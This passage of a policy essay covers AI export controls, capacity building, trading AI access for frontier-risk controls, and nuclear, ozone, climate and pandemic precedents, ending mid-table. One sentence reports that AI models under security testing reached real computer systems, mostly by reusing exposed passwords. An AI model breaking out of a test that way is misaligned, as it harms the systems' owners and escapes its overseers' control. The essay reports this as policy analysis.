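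The leniency makes commercial and diplomatic sense. At a Brookings Institution dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one suggestion was that China delivers more capacity building through open models than through diplomatic promises. Participants also saw commercial pressure moving Chinese companies to a mix of open and closed releases. Malaysia adapts Chinese open models on local machines. If the best models stay closed, sovereign systems like Malaysia's will fall behind unless Beijing grants a licence for something newer.

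### How American controls look from outside

Countries without frontier models have seen two kinds of American restriction, one of which covers chips. For countries such as Brazil and India, the Biden administration's short-lived 2025 cap on chip sales to most countries was a warning that their access depended on American decisions they had no part in, whoever won the next election.

The second restriction was the June order on Anthropic's models. The Straits Times reported that American officials were worried that foreign military intelligence services would misuse them. That is a legitimate worry about a system that can find software weaknesses, but the order covered all foreigners, so it treated a Kenyan bank the same as a Russian spy agency. The government lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place. In early July, Mythos was still available only to some American organisations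 that Washington trusted.

A government abroad could conclude that its ministries should not build a tax system or a hospital service on a model that a foreign official can switch off. It could also conclude that the United States considers powerful models dangerous, despite what it says about adoption at summits, and that American organisations may get the strongest tools for finding weaknesses in their software while everyone else waits for the fixes.

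Participants in the Brookings dialogue said that many allies in Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. They also said that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were too expensive or hard to get, or were using both. The order was meant to keep a dangerous capability out of hostile hands, but it may therefore have made open models, which nobody can withdraw, more attractive. At the Geneva meeting in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries. Open models already provide this, while closed models could do so only through a contract that the supplier's government agreed to respect.

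Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were also frightened of Mythos and feared Washington would use it against China. The episode therefore gave Beijing a reason to guard its own models, but it also helped promote them.

### When is a control discriminatory?

Every export control treats some buyers worse than others. China's resolution 78/311 asks for a non-discriminatory business environment only for safe, secure and trustworthy systems, which leaves open the harder question of how to treat other systems. A pharmacist who refuses morphine to a customer without a prescription is discriminating in a sense, but few people object, because the refusal depends on the danger of the drug and the customer can get a prescription.

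The same reasoning gives a rough test for AI controls. A control looks like a safety measure if it is tied to a dangerous capability, also binds people in the country that imposes it, and sets conditions for access that a buyer can meet. It looks discriminatory if access depends on nationality or friendship and nothing the buyer does would change the decision.

As written, the June order fails on the first and second counts because it depended on citizenship and left Americans free to use the models. It does better on the third, because new safeguards ended the restriction on Fable. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, which was more even-handed than the order, although the company did so for practical reasons.

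The American chip controls on China fail more clearly. A chip has no dangerous ability of its own, and Chinese developers cannot qualify to buy the best ones by adopting safety practices. American officials can still defend the controls as a way to reduce catastrophic risk if they believe that having fewer frontier developers, or giving the more careful ones a longer lead, makes disaster less likely. That argument depends on the United States using its lead to be careful, so it is hard to make to a third country while the United States opposes mandatory safety rules for its own companies. The 2025 cap on other countries' purchases was a mixed case, because a government could raise its limit by aligning its own controls with American controls. Those governments might have seen this as a reasonable condition or as a demand for allegiance.

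China's draft does better on its face, since it sorts technologies by type and the spokesperson said it targets no particular country or region. But in the same interview the spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for technology exports among members of WAICO. If the United States had offered easier chip licences to members of Pax Silica, Beijing would have called it an exclusive group. WAICO membership is open to more countries, and helping partners is normal diplomacy, but signing a Chinese agreement does not make a country better at keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists.

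Some justified controls would still produce unequal results. If a developer restricts a model with biological skills to laboratories that pass a security check, most of those that pass will be in rich countries, because laboratories there already have the locks, trained staff and paperwork. The fair remedy is to offer the same check everywhere and help laboratories in poorer countries meet it, rather than lower the standard, which would please more governments but defeat the purpose of the check.

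### Skills that serve both purposes

That remedy is itself capacity building, as is much else that frontier-risk controls need. The case for capacity building is strongest with open-weight models, because their developers cannot see misuse. Only local people can notice it, such as victims, police, bank security staff, or officials at the ministry that bought the system. As open models spread, more countries need more people who can recognize misuse, whatever one thinks of the releases.

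Testing, monitoring and incident response need rather different skills. Testing means checking a model before a ministry buys it, which is harder if, as the panel complains, government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Monitoring means looking at what the system does once real users have it. Incident response means finding the affected machines, shutting them down and warning others. It is probably the most urgent of the three, because attackers are already at work.

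The British agency's findings support this order of priorities. If good security practice prevents nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the agency has seen, then a course on updating software and protecting passwords is a defence against frontier AI. Defenders also need help to keep pace with attackers. According to Martin's September article, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If that is true of well-funded British organisations, the problem is probably worse for a provincial hospital with one computer technician.

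Closed models can cause incidents abroad too. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems while their developers or others were testing the models' security skills. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The owner of such a system needs someone who can tell an escaped test from a criminal attack and knows whom to call, but few governments, even rich ones, have such a person.

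Testing skills can help attackers. The attackers' tools in the NCSC's account began as software for testing defences. But these tools are already public, so teaching a national response team to use them gives attackers almost no help. Tests for biological or chemical weapons skills are riskier to share, because a good test question can itself reveal how to make a weapon. A few institutions should hold those tests and share the results, perhaps through the kind of mutual recognition of safety tests that China proposed in 2025.

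A second objection is that a small country's safety institute has no power over a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco. The institute cannot stop a release, but it can refuse a purchase, set conditions for running a model in public services, and publish what it finds. If several institutes published the same finding, companies would find it hard to ignore, particularly those that sell to governments.

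The third and most serious concern is that talk of safety skills could replace limits on the companies that build the models. No response team can contain a pandemic by itself, and a country with excellent monitoring can still suffer from a model that should never have been made public. Local skills reduce the damage from models that are already out, but they have much less effect on the next release, which depends on decisions in two countries.

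The Brookings participants gave two examples of areas where China and the United States could usefully cooperate: responding to incidents involving open-weight models and reporting systemic risks in the financial sector. A warning from Beijing to Washington about a faulty open model would reach both governments but not a water company in Peru that runs a copy, because the developer does not know the company exists and only somebody in Peru could find it.

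## Could development benefits be traded for controls on catastrophic risk?

Limits on the next generation of frontier models depend mostly on the United States and China, and neither has promised the other any. A government that would refuse a limit offered by itself might accept it in a larger deal that brings something it wants more than avoiding the limit, an approach known as issue linkage. China wants access to technology and help for developing countries, and some Western governments want controls on catastrophic risk, so a trade looks possible.

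### A worked example

Suppose that the West, treated for simplicity as one government, wants China to make its companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that fail. The rule would slow Chinese developers, a loss of 4 units for China, and make the West safer, a gain of 6. China wants an access package, such as permission to buy better chips. The package would be a gain of 5 for China and a loss of 3 for the West, mostly because it would shorten the West's technological lead. The numbers are invented, and a unit is an amount of whatever a government cares about, whether money, security or prestige.

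| Deal | China | West |
|---|---|---|
| Risk control alone | −4 | +6 |
| Access package alone | +5 | −3 |
| Both together | +1 | +3 |

China would reject the control and the West would reject the development package if each were proposed separately, but both would accept the two together. The governments receiving the two concessions gain 11 units in total and the governments making them lose 7, which leaves 4 to share. If the total losses were greater than the total gains, combining the concessions would not help.

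The West could also pay China 5 units of cash, which would leave each side 1 unit better off. The chips are a better payment because the West loses less by exporting them than China gains, and an export licence doesn't require a vote on sending public money to Beijing.

### How the trade could fail

Most of the benefits China publicly demands would go to other countries. Suppose the package consists of training, data centres and subsidised models for developing countries, and China values this at only 2, for the goodwill and perhaps some sales. China then loses 2 overall and refuses the deal, even if the developing countries would gain more than anyone. The West could win China's agreement by adding something, such as a few chip licences, from which China gains more than 2 and the West loses less than 3. But China would then be agreeing because of the chips, and the help for developing countries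 would be a by-product.

Outsiders can't know whether the right number is 2 or 5. Chinese speeches at the UN suggest a high number, but the published accounts of China's talks with Washington are probably a better guide, and they suggest a low one because they do not mention development.

China might also accept the package and then break its promise. Suppose it does so with probability *p*, a broken promise gives the West nothing, and the West cannot take the package back. The West's expected gain is then 6 × (1 − *p*) − 3, which is positive only if *p* is below one half.

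China faces a similar risk, since Washington might withdraw the chips after Chinese companies have accepted the tests. If the probability of that is *q*, China's expected gain is 5 × (1 − *q*) − 4, which is positive only if *q* is below one fifth. With these numbers, China can tolerate much less doubt than the West can, and Washington's quick reversal on its 2025 chip rule gives China reason to doubt. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, expect countries to be sceptical of such promises in general. They point out that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023.

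The terms of a deal can change these thresholds. If the West could recover 2 of its 3 units after a breach, it could accept any *p* below three quarters. The West can end access to a model over the internet, but it cannot take back downloaded weights. However, China has less reason to rely on access that the West can easily end, so a term that reassures one side may alarm the other.

The governments could instead exchange their concessions in yearly instalments. Over ten years, each instalment would bring China a net gain of 0.1. If China broke the agreement in the first year, it would save 0.4 but lose the 0.9 from the other nine. By the seventh year, however, it would have only 0.3 left to lose, so it would gain by cheating. If the West foresees this, it will stop delivering sooner. An agreement without a fixed end avoids the problem, provided that the West would notice a breach within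 the year. Even that would not help if one country expected to gain so large a lead in AI that nobody could punish it afterwards.

The package itself may make a catastrophe more likely, for example if it gives access to the weights of a dangerous model. If the West puts that added risk at more than 3, it ends up worse off than if it had offered nothing.

Sharing can also affect how fast countries race to build AI. Dennis and colleagues explain that a country with a guaranteed share of the benefits has less to fear from losing the race, and may prefer its share to a reckless attempt to win. But in some models of competition, sharing technology can intensify the race, because it narrows the gap and a country that had given up may decide it can win. On this reasoning, money and finished services are safer to share than the methods for building frontier models.

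A package may also be worth less to its recipients than the West assumes. If they can download a good Chinese model for free, subsidised access to an American one is worth only what it adds to the Chinese model. Every strong open-weight release therefore reduces what Western governments can ask for in return for access.

Finally, China may not need development benefits in return for controls. If the tests protect China by 4 or more, they cover their own cost, and Beijing should adopt them whatever the West does. Its October proposal to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code came without any Western concession. Dennis and colleagues give an example from space, where the United States shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions between satellites. But a government that could receive benefits for adopting a control has a reason to hide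 how much the control is worth to it, and may even delay a rule it wants so that it can trade it later.

The example leaves out Western restraint, although most leading developers are American. If each side lost 4 by testing its own models and gained 6 from the other's tests, each would come out 2 ahead without any access package. Washington has refused binding rules for its own companies, so for now any chips it offered would be a substitute for American restraint. Beijing could fairly ask why only Chinese companies should slow down.

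### What researchers have proposed

Dennis and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) or the University of Oxford, describe how governments and companies could share money, access to finished models, and resources such as compute and data. They suggest making some of this conditional on joining safety agreements. A country with a small AI industry may stay out for fear that the rules would stop the industry growing, but access to better technology could outweigh that fear.

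Subsidised access need not be very expensive. Dennis and colleagues estimate that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month in early 2025, or 17 per cent of Ethiopia's monthly output per person. At that price, a million subscriptions would cost $216 million a year. The supplier could also switch them off, which protects the West in the worked example but makes them a poor choice for a hospital system to rely on.

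China fits awkwardly into this scheme because Dennis and colleagues count it, with the United States, as a frontier state, which makes it mainly a provider of benefits. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competitors limited benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect sharing with rivals to be politically harder, and riskier for security, than helping other countries.

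The most complete plan for a club of countries is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. It proposes that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply to found a club whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The countries that gained most would pay, and poorer members could choose among subsidised models, dedicated computing capacity, help with adapting models, training and cash. O'Keefe presents these benefits as compensation for the burden of the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

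O'Keefe also warns against giving members anything they could keep after leaving, such as chips or model weights. That makes sense for security, but it rules out much of what a government wants if it is seeking independence from foreign suppliers. Cash, training and local versions of modest models would be easier to reconcile with both security and independence.

Two developments since 2024 have weakened the plan. It requires the American government to regulate its own frontier developers, and in June 2026 the Trump administration disclaimed mandatory licensing. It also depends on members having nowhere else to buy chips, yet Malaysia already runs a national AI system on Chinese ones. O'Keefe had warned that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the club unless it admitted China, but left open whether to admit only democracies.

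Other proposals rely on compute alone. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why a government can attach conditions to chips more easily than to data or algorithms. Officials can find large clusters, refuse buyers, count chips and measure how much computing they do. A government could therefore offer compute to users who accept limits on what they train, although Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagree among themselves about which controls would be desirable.

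Chinese researchers have designed financial incentives for development but have not tied them to safety. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes special AI development funds at the World Bank and regional banks, bonds for sustainable AI development, and pools of public and private money for data centres. Countries that met agreed development targets could also receive debt relief. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work for the conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, with input from people at companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax.

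Lenders could quite easily adapt the debt proposal for such a trade. A country might earn relief by setting up an incident-reporting office or a model-testing laboratory, as well as by training engineers. The World Internet Conference does not suggest linking relief to safety measures, but elsewhere in the same document it proposes emergency powers for countries to jointly suspend hazardous research, halt dangerous deployments and restrict funding. Those powers go well beyond anything the Chinese government has accepted.

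Some treaty proposals combine development benefits with controls on catastrophic risk but give little detail about the exchange. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes limiting the computing power used to train AI, and its seventh article commits members to work in good faith towards spreading the benefits of safe AI worldwide. That commitment is too vague for a finance ministry to budget for. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) is more specific. It describes a joint safety project whose members could own commercially valuable innovations together or license them cheaply, while the safety findings would be public.

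Developing countries could offer trade restrictions in return for development benefits, even though few of them train frontier models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a scheme in which countries earn a safety certificate, partly by restricting trade in AI products with countries that have none. If India, Brazil and Indonesia joined, developers in uncertified countries would lose large markets. Their participation would therefore be valuable to the West, which could negotiate with them directly, without China's consent. If China stayed out, they would lose cheap Chinese models, so the access package offered to them would have to be generous.

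| Proposal | Who gives | Who gets, and in return for what | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | Frontier states and AI companies | Countries that join safety agreements | Auditors, and cloud providers that check how customers use compute |
| O'Keefe | Members that gain most from frontier AI | Other members, especially in the Global South, for regulating AI and helping to keep risky systems from outsiders | International inspectors, fellow members, and powerful members' intelligence and police services |
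| Sastry and colleagues | Governments and companies that control chips | Users who accept limits on training or use | Cloud providers, a chip registry or controls built into the chips |
| World Internet Conference | Development banks and private investors | Developing countries that meet development targets | An international review of countries' commitments, with no separate check on the loans |

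### Who would check

In the worked example, the deal depends on *p*, the chance that China cheats, and inspections affect *p* more than goodwill does. Compute is fairly easy to check. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, reports from cloud companies on large training jobs, and limits on how chips connect, which would stop a buyer from combining small clusters into a giant one. They also discuss a system in which a risky training run could start only if several parties agreed.

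A duty to test models for dangerous abilities would be harder to verify than a cap on compute. A registry shows that a company has a large cluster, and a cloud provider can see that a training run took place, but neither reveals whether the company's testers looked hard for dangerous skills or reported what they found. To check, an outsider would have to run the tests again with access to the model itself. Chinese and American companies would be reluctant to give that access to each other's inspectors. But a cap on compute would require each country to give up more, so it would need larger development benefits in return.

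Every method also has drawbacks for honest users. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring can expose personal data and commercial secrets, and that control over compute can concentrate power. Strict conditions give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or find another supplier. Dennis and colleagues write that controls built into chips still need substantial research.

Each side could accept findings from a third country's institute instead of sending its own inspectors. India, Kenya and Singapore are all interested in testing, and helping one of them build a first-rate laboratory would count as capacity building. Building the laboratory would take years, and both sides would have to trust it with their best models.

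### Has any government offered such a trade?

No government appears to have publicly offered access to AI in return for frontier-risk controls, though the two subjects have come up at the same meetings. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing, and that by September the chips already licensed for sale to China were still held up. Whoever was responsible, the delay would make a new promise of chips harder to believe.

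The Washington summit of September 2026 looked more like a bargain. The Associated Press story in ABC News lists the AI incident channel and the November dialogue alongside trade matters. The two leaders extended a trade truce by two months, and their governments were still working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods and on American concerns about rare earths. According to the White House, China also agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028.

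A package this broad lets each government weigh one item against another, and Beijing had accepted the incident channel only days after declining to do so immediately. The channel may therefore have been part of a trade. But neither government described it as one, and the channel requires so little of Beijing that it may have accepted because it found the channel useful. None of the trade items concerned capacity building.

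In November the United States said it had obtained an understanding with China that humans would control military AI. Udinmwen reported that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. The United States thus seems to have gained a modest commitment on risk without giving China more access. This supports the idea that China will accept some measures without concessions in return because they protect China too, though a limit on frontier models would require it to give up much more.

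Washington has come closer to conditional access in its dealings with third countries. The Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies, and covered the storage of advanced model weights as well as chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It offered countries more chips in exchange for aligning their controls with America's, but the conditions mainly concerned keeping technology away from rivals.

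CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave the Trump administration advice with the same aim. It recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in compute. Those safeguards might also prevent theft of dangerous models, which would reduce catastrophic risk, but they would not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

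The Biden administration also pledged $100 million for AI capacity building in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues cite the pledge as a sign of growing interest in benefit sharing and mention no safety commitment in return. Wang Yi attached no safety conditions to China's 2024 Action Plan. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Free models win goodwill, but China can't trade access to them for safety commitments once it has released them.

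Each side has further reasons not to make the offer. American officials believe their technological lead already protects them, so trading part of it for a Chinese promise looks to them like giving up one protection to get another. Chinese officials describe access as a right, and accepting safety rules in exchange for it would weaken that claim.

### Wang Yi and the "selective approach"

The best textual evidence that China might want a trade is in Wang Yi's September 2024 speech in New York, in which he announced the Action Plan. Wang began his principles for AI governance with a call for balance. He said that governance concerned ethics, safety, standards and norms, capacity building, and institutions, and that "a biased or selective approach is neither advisable nor feasible".

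This could be read as a demand for linkage. If a selective approach is not feasible, governments that want safety rules cannot have them without capacity building. Wang's next principle gives this reading some support, because he urged countries not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate", language Beijing commonly uses about American technology controls. A Western diplomat could take the two principles together to mean that China will cooperate on safety only in return for open trade in technology.

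The rest of the speech better fits a weaker reading, that Wang was asking for talks that covered every subject and not proposing a trade, in which China's agreement on one subject would depend on getting its way on another. He named no safety measure that China would accept if it got its way or refuse if it didn't. He also announced ten actions to help developing countries, which a negotiator who wanted something in return might have held back.

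Wang also spoke four months after the Seoul statement on severe AI risk, which China did not sign. His remark makes sense as a complaint about meetings where Western governments and their allies chose the subject. Even so, a full agenda would make a trade easier, since governments can hardly exchange concessions on subjects that one of them won't discuss.

China's later conduct also counts against the stronger reading, that it would refuse all safety measures until it got access. In September 2026 it agreed to the incident channel, even though chip controls had not been on the agenda when Washington proposed it. Beijing may still want concessions in return for a more restrictive measure, such as a limit on training or release, since nobody has yet proposed one to it.

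A Western negotiator could find out fairly easily whether such a trade is possible by asking China what it would need to begin the joint risk assessments that its Action Plan supports, for example with Britain and Brazil. China would either list its demands or start the work.

### Should safety be for sale?

Some people will object that a country able to prevent a catastrophe ought to do so without payment. Payment could also make matters worse, because if rich governments pay others to abandon dangerous projects, somebody may start one in order to be paid to stop.

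Developing countries can also argue that, if access to AI is a right, they should not have to accept controls in return for it. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could abuse conditions on access. It could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could wait until a country's public services depended on its models, then threaten to cut off access. They also point to lasting resentment over the nuclear non-proliferation treaty's unequal rules. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that governments and companies develop and govern AI within existing imbalances of power, and that rivalry between the United States and China shapes who benefits.

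Beijing can make a version of this complaint too. Chinese companies bought advanced American chips much more freely before October 2022. Washington would count a new chip export licence as a concession, while Beijing would see it as partly restoring access the United States had taken away. Chinese leaders would therefore find it harder to defend making concessions in return, even though Chinese developers would gain the same computing power.

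One reply to these objections is that it is fair for people who benefit from a safety measure to help pay for it. A poor country that sets up a laboratory to test AI models pays for the building, staff and equipment, but much of the added safety goes to people elsewhere. The same applies to a developer's home country when it bears the cost of a delay that protects the whole world. Another reply is that if governments would adopt a control only in return for compensation, refusing to pay because they should act from duty leaves everyone exposed to the danger, including the countries least able to protect themselves.

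This reply is strongest where the payment covers the cost of a safety measure, such as a laboratory, a secure data centre or an incident-response team. It is weakest where a government is paid to drop a project it should never have begun, because the largest payment would go to the government whose project was furthest along.

Conditions on aid should also depend on what is being offered. Withholding storm warnings or courses for officials until a government accepts rules on frontier AI would be simple pressure, and it would hurt farmers and patients who had no part in the decision. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting low-risk help of this kind immediately. But suppliers of very large clusters or models with dangerous capabilities ought to require security and testing from any buyer, whether or not there is a bargain. Chips for China fall in between, because a chip is harmless by itself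 but developers need chips to train the models that the tests would cover.

Poor countries could also help write the conditions. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to decide which benefits would make the agreement attractive and to help shape the rest of it from the beginning. That would not remove the difference in power, but it would let them refuse a term before they depended on the technology. They could insist, for example, that American and Chinese companies pass the same tests at home that a ministry in Nairobi must require of the models it buys.

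## What do earlier bargains between technology access and restraint show?

Governments have traded technology, money and medicines for restraint before, so an exchange of AI access for frontier-risk controls would have precedents. The best known concern nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, greenhouse gases and dangerous viruses. China's role in them has varied. It opposed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s and joined only in 1992, it became the main recipient of ozone funding, and rich governments want it to become a climate donor.

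### Nuclear energy for giving up the bomb

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Under its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*), only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, because they exploded one before 1967. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and members able to help must do so, with regard to the needs of poorer regions. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

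Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles China's claim that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, but the sentence that states the right to peaceful nuclear energy also requires countries to exercise it "in conformity with" their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. Developing countries still defend that right as theirs, so a right to AI need not rule out safety conditions. A developing country could reply that the nuclear conditions were unequal from the start.

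Under Article III of the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material in the civil programmes of members without nuclear weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept this monitoring. Inspectors can also miss what a government hides. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, and the IAEA then sought wider powers of inspection.

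The promised help has arrived, but in small amounts. In 2024 the IAEA's members paid 95 per cent of the €96 million target for technical cooperation, and other donations raised the total to €135 million, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). China's share of the target was nearly 15 per cent, second only to that of the United States. The IAEA told its board that the programme reached 151 countries and territories, so the average was below €1 million each. Health, food and safety received the most money in 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026).

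Members without weapons have three main complaints. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), made for a large group of mostly developing countries, objects to "undue restrictions" on nuclear exports, asks for money for unfunded projects, and objects that some countries outside the treaty have obtained nuclear material and expertise, particularly from nuclear powers. The last complaint has merit, because in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India, which never joined the treaty, from their rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. India gained much of the benefit of membership without promising to forgo nuclear weapons.

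India had also shown how civil technology could be misused. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan enriched uranium with the help of designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from a civil project in the Netherlands, and Israel's presumed arsenal depends on a reactor that France helped build. Neither Pakistan nor Israel joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Article X requires a member that withdraws to give only three months' notice and its reasons, and the member keeps whatever its scientists have learned.

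Even so, most countries have kept their promise. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. American alliances also helped by giving Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

The nuclear powers have done less to keep their side of the bargain. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. But the five nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. When the conference president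 then sought agreement only on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

### Money for giving up CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply. China and India refused to join, because rich countries had caused most of the damage and the two governments wanted them to pay for the switch.

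China and India's bargaining power came from the CFCs they might produce later. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four. They used only a small part of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals but had 35 per cent of its people. By one projection, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four had followed the Protocol's rules.

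Rich governments gave way on funding in London in June 1990. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the head of the UN's environment programme warned that there could be "no meaningful Protocol" without incentives for developing countries. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The meeting set up a Multilateral Fund, and the Indian and Chinese delegates then said they would recommend the amended text to their governments. China acceded in 1991 and India in 1992.

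The new terms made each side's duties depend on the other's. Under UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, the Fund meets "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying, and the money must be additional to other aid. Developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" that money and on the transfer of technology. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may say so, and the other members may not start proceedings against it until they have considered its case. Donors who fail to pay therefore weaken their own right to complain, which addresses the fear that one side will take its benefits and break its promise.

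The Fund has paid out steadily, disbursing $3.9 billion by 2025 against donor pledges of $5.14 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth reports that Chinese companies have received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total.

Indian critics wanted more aid, and in a different form. About ten years after the Protocol, Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* estimated the cost to India at $1.6 billion, while the money approved over four years was about $24 million. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* criticizes the Fund for paying for technology from multinational companies while deferring a $2.8 million Indian project to make a substitute, because the project would have created a new plant instead of replacing an old one.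 The same question arises when a country learns AI on Chinese or American systems, since the help may solve the problem but leave the country a customer of the supplier.

Governments report their own production and trade, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for pilot projects to improve such monitoring.

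Restraint has held better under the Montreal Protocol than in any of the other cases. Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs, halons and three other chemicals. They are also ahead of schedule on HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals that first replaced CFCs. However, in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, worries that production of HCFCs has been higher than their consumption in each year from 2014 onwards.

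### Climate finance

The UN climate convention of 1992 gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all must act, but rich countries must lead and help poorer ones with the cost. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 accordingly set binding limits on emissions for industrialised countries only. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that left developing countries without commitments, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. China, which had no target, became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide within about ten years. Anyone who proposes frontier AI controls for only one of the two leading countries can expect the same objection.

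At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, rich governments set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, in the context of meaningful action on emissions and openness about it. By the OECD's count, they raised about $83 billion in 2020 and passed $100 billion only in 2022. Most of the public money was loans. Governments had never agreed on a definition of climate finance, so donors largely decided what to count, and the OECD's own members are mostly rich countries. The Green Climate Fund, where developing countries hold half the board seats, provides a small part of the total. It approved a record $3.26 billion in 2025, according to Devex's *Green Climate Fund hits record $3.26B in project finance for 2025*.

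The late payment did more harm through lost trust than through lost money. In Glasgow in 2021, governments recorded their "deep regret" that donors had missed the goal, and negotiators from poor countries have cited the failure ever since. The Baku summit of 2024 set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, far below the $1.3 trillion that developing countries had sought. India's delegate denounced the deal minutes after the chair declared it adopted.

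It is harder to show that the delay raised emissions. World emissions are higher than in 2009, but growing economies would probably have burned more coal anyway. India said in 2022 that it would draw half its power capacity from non-fossil sources by 2030, with the help of foreign technology and cheap finance. It reached the target in 2025, mainly because solar power had become cheap.

### Virus samples for vaccines

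In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed that companies using the organization's flu samples would contribute money and reserve some of their pandemic vaccines or other products for the WHO. The agreement covered only influenza, so it did not help when Covid-19 arrived and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines.

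The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, extends the idea to other pathogens. Countries would exercise restraint by quickly sharing samples and genetic sequences instead of withholding samples until somebody pays. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

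Governments left the details to an annex, due by the Assembly of May 2026. Developing countries wanted binding contracts and a record of who uses the sequences, while countries with large drug industries feared that this would slow research. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications, so nobody has yet received a vaccine under it. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, left the negotiations in 2025.

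Genetic sequences are a problem for this bargain because they are digital. In January 2020 Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus, and companies abroad began to design vaccines without receiving a sample. A country that publishes a sequence gives up its bargaining power at once and may wait a year for the vaccine. China likewise gives up bargaining power when its companies publish open-weight models.

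### Which conditions mattered, and does AI meet them?

The table gives judgments about the conditions that seem to separate the ozone bargain from the others.

| Condition | Nuclear | Ozone | Climate | Pandemics | AI |
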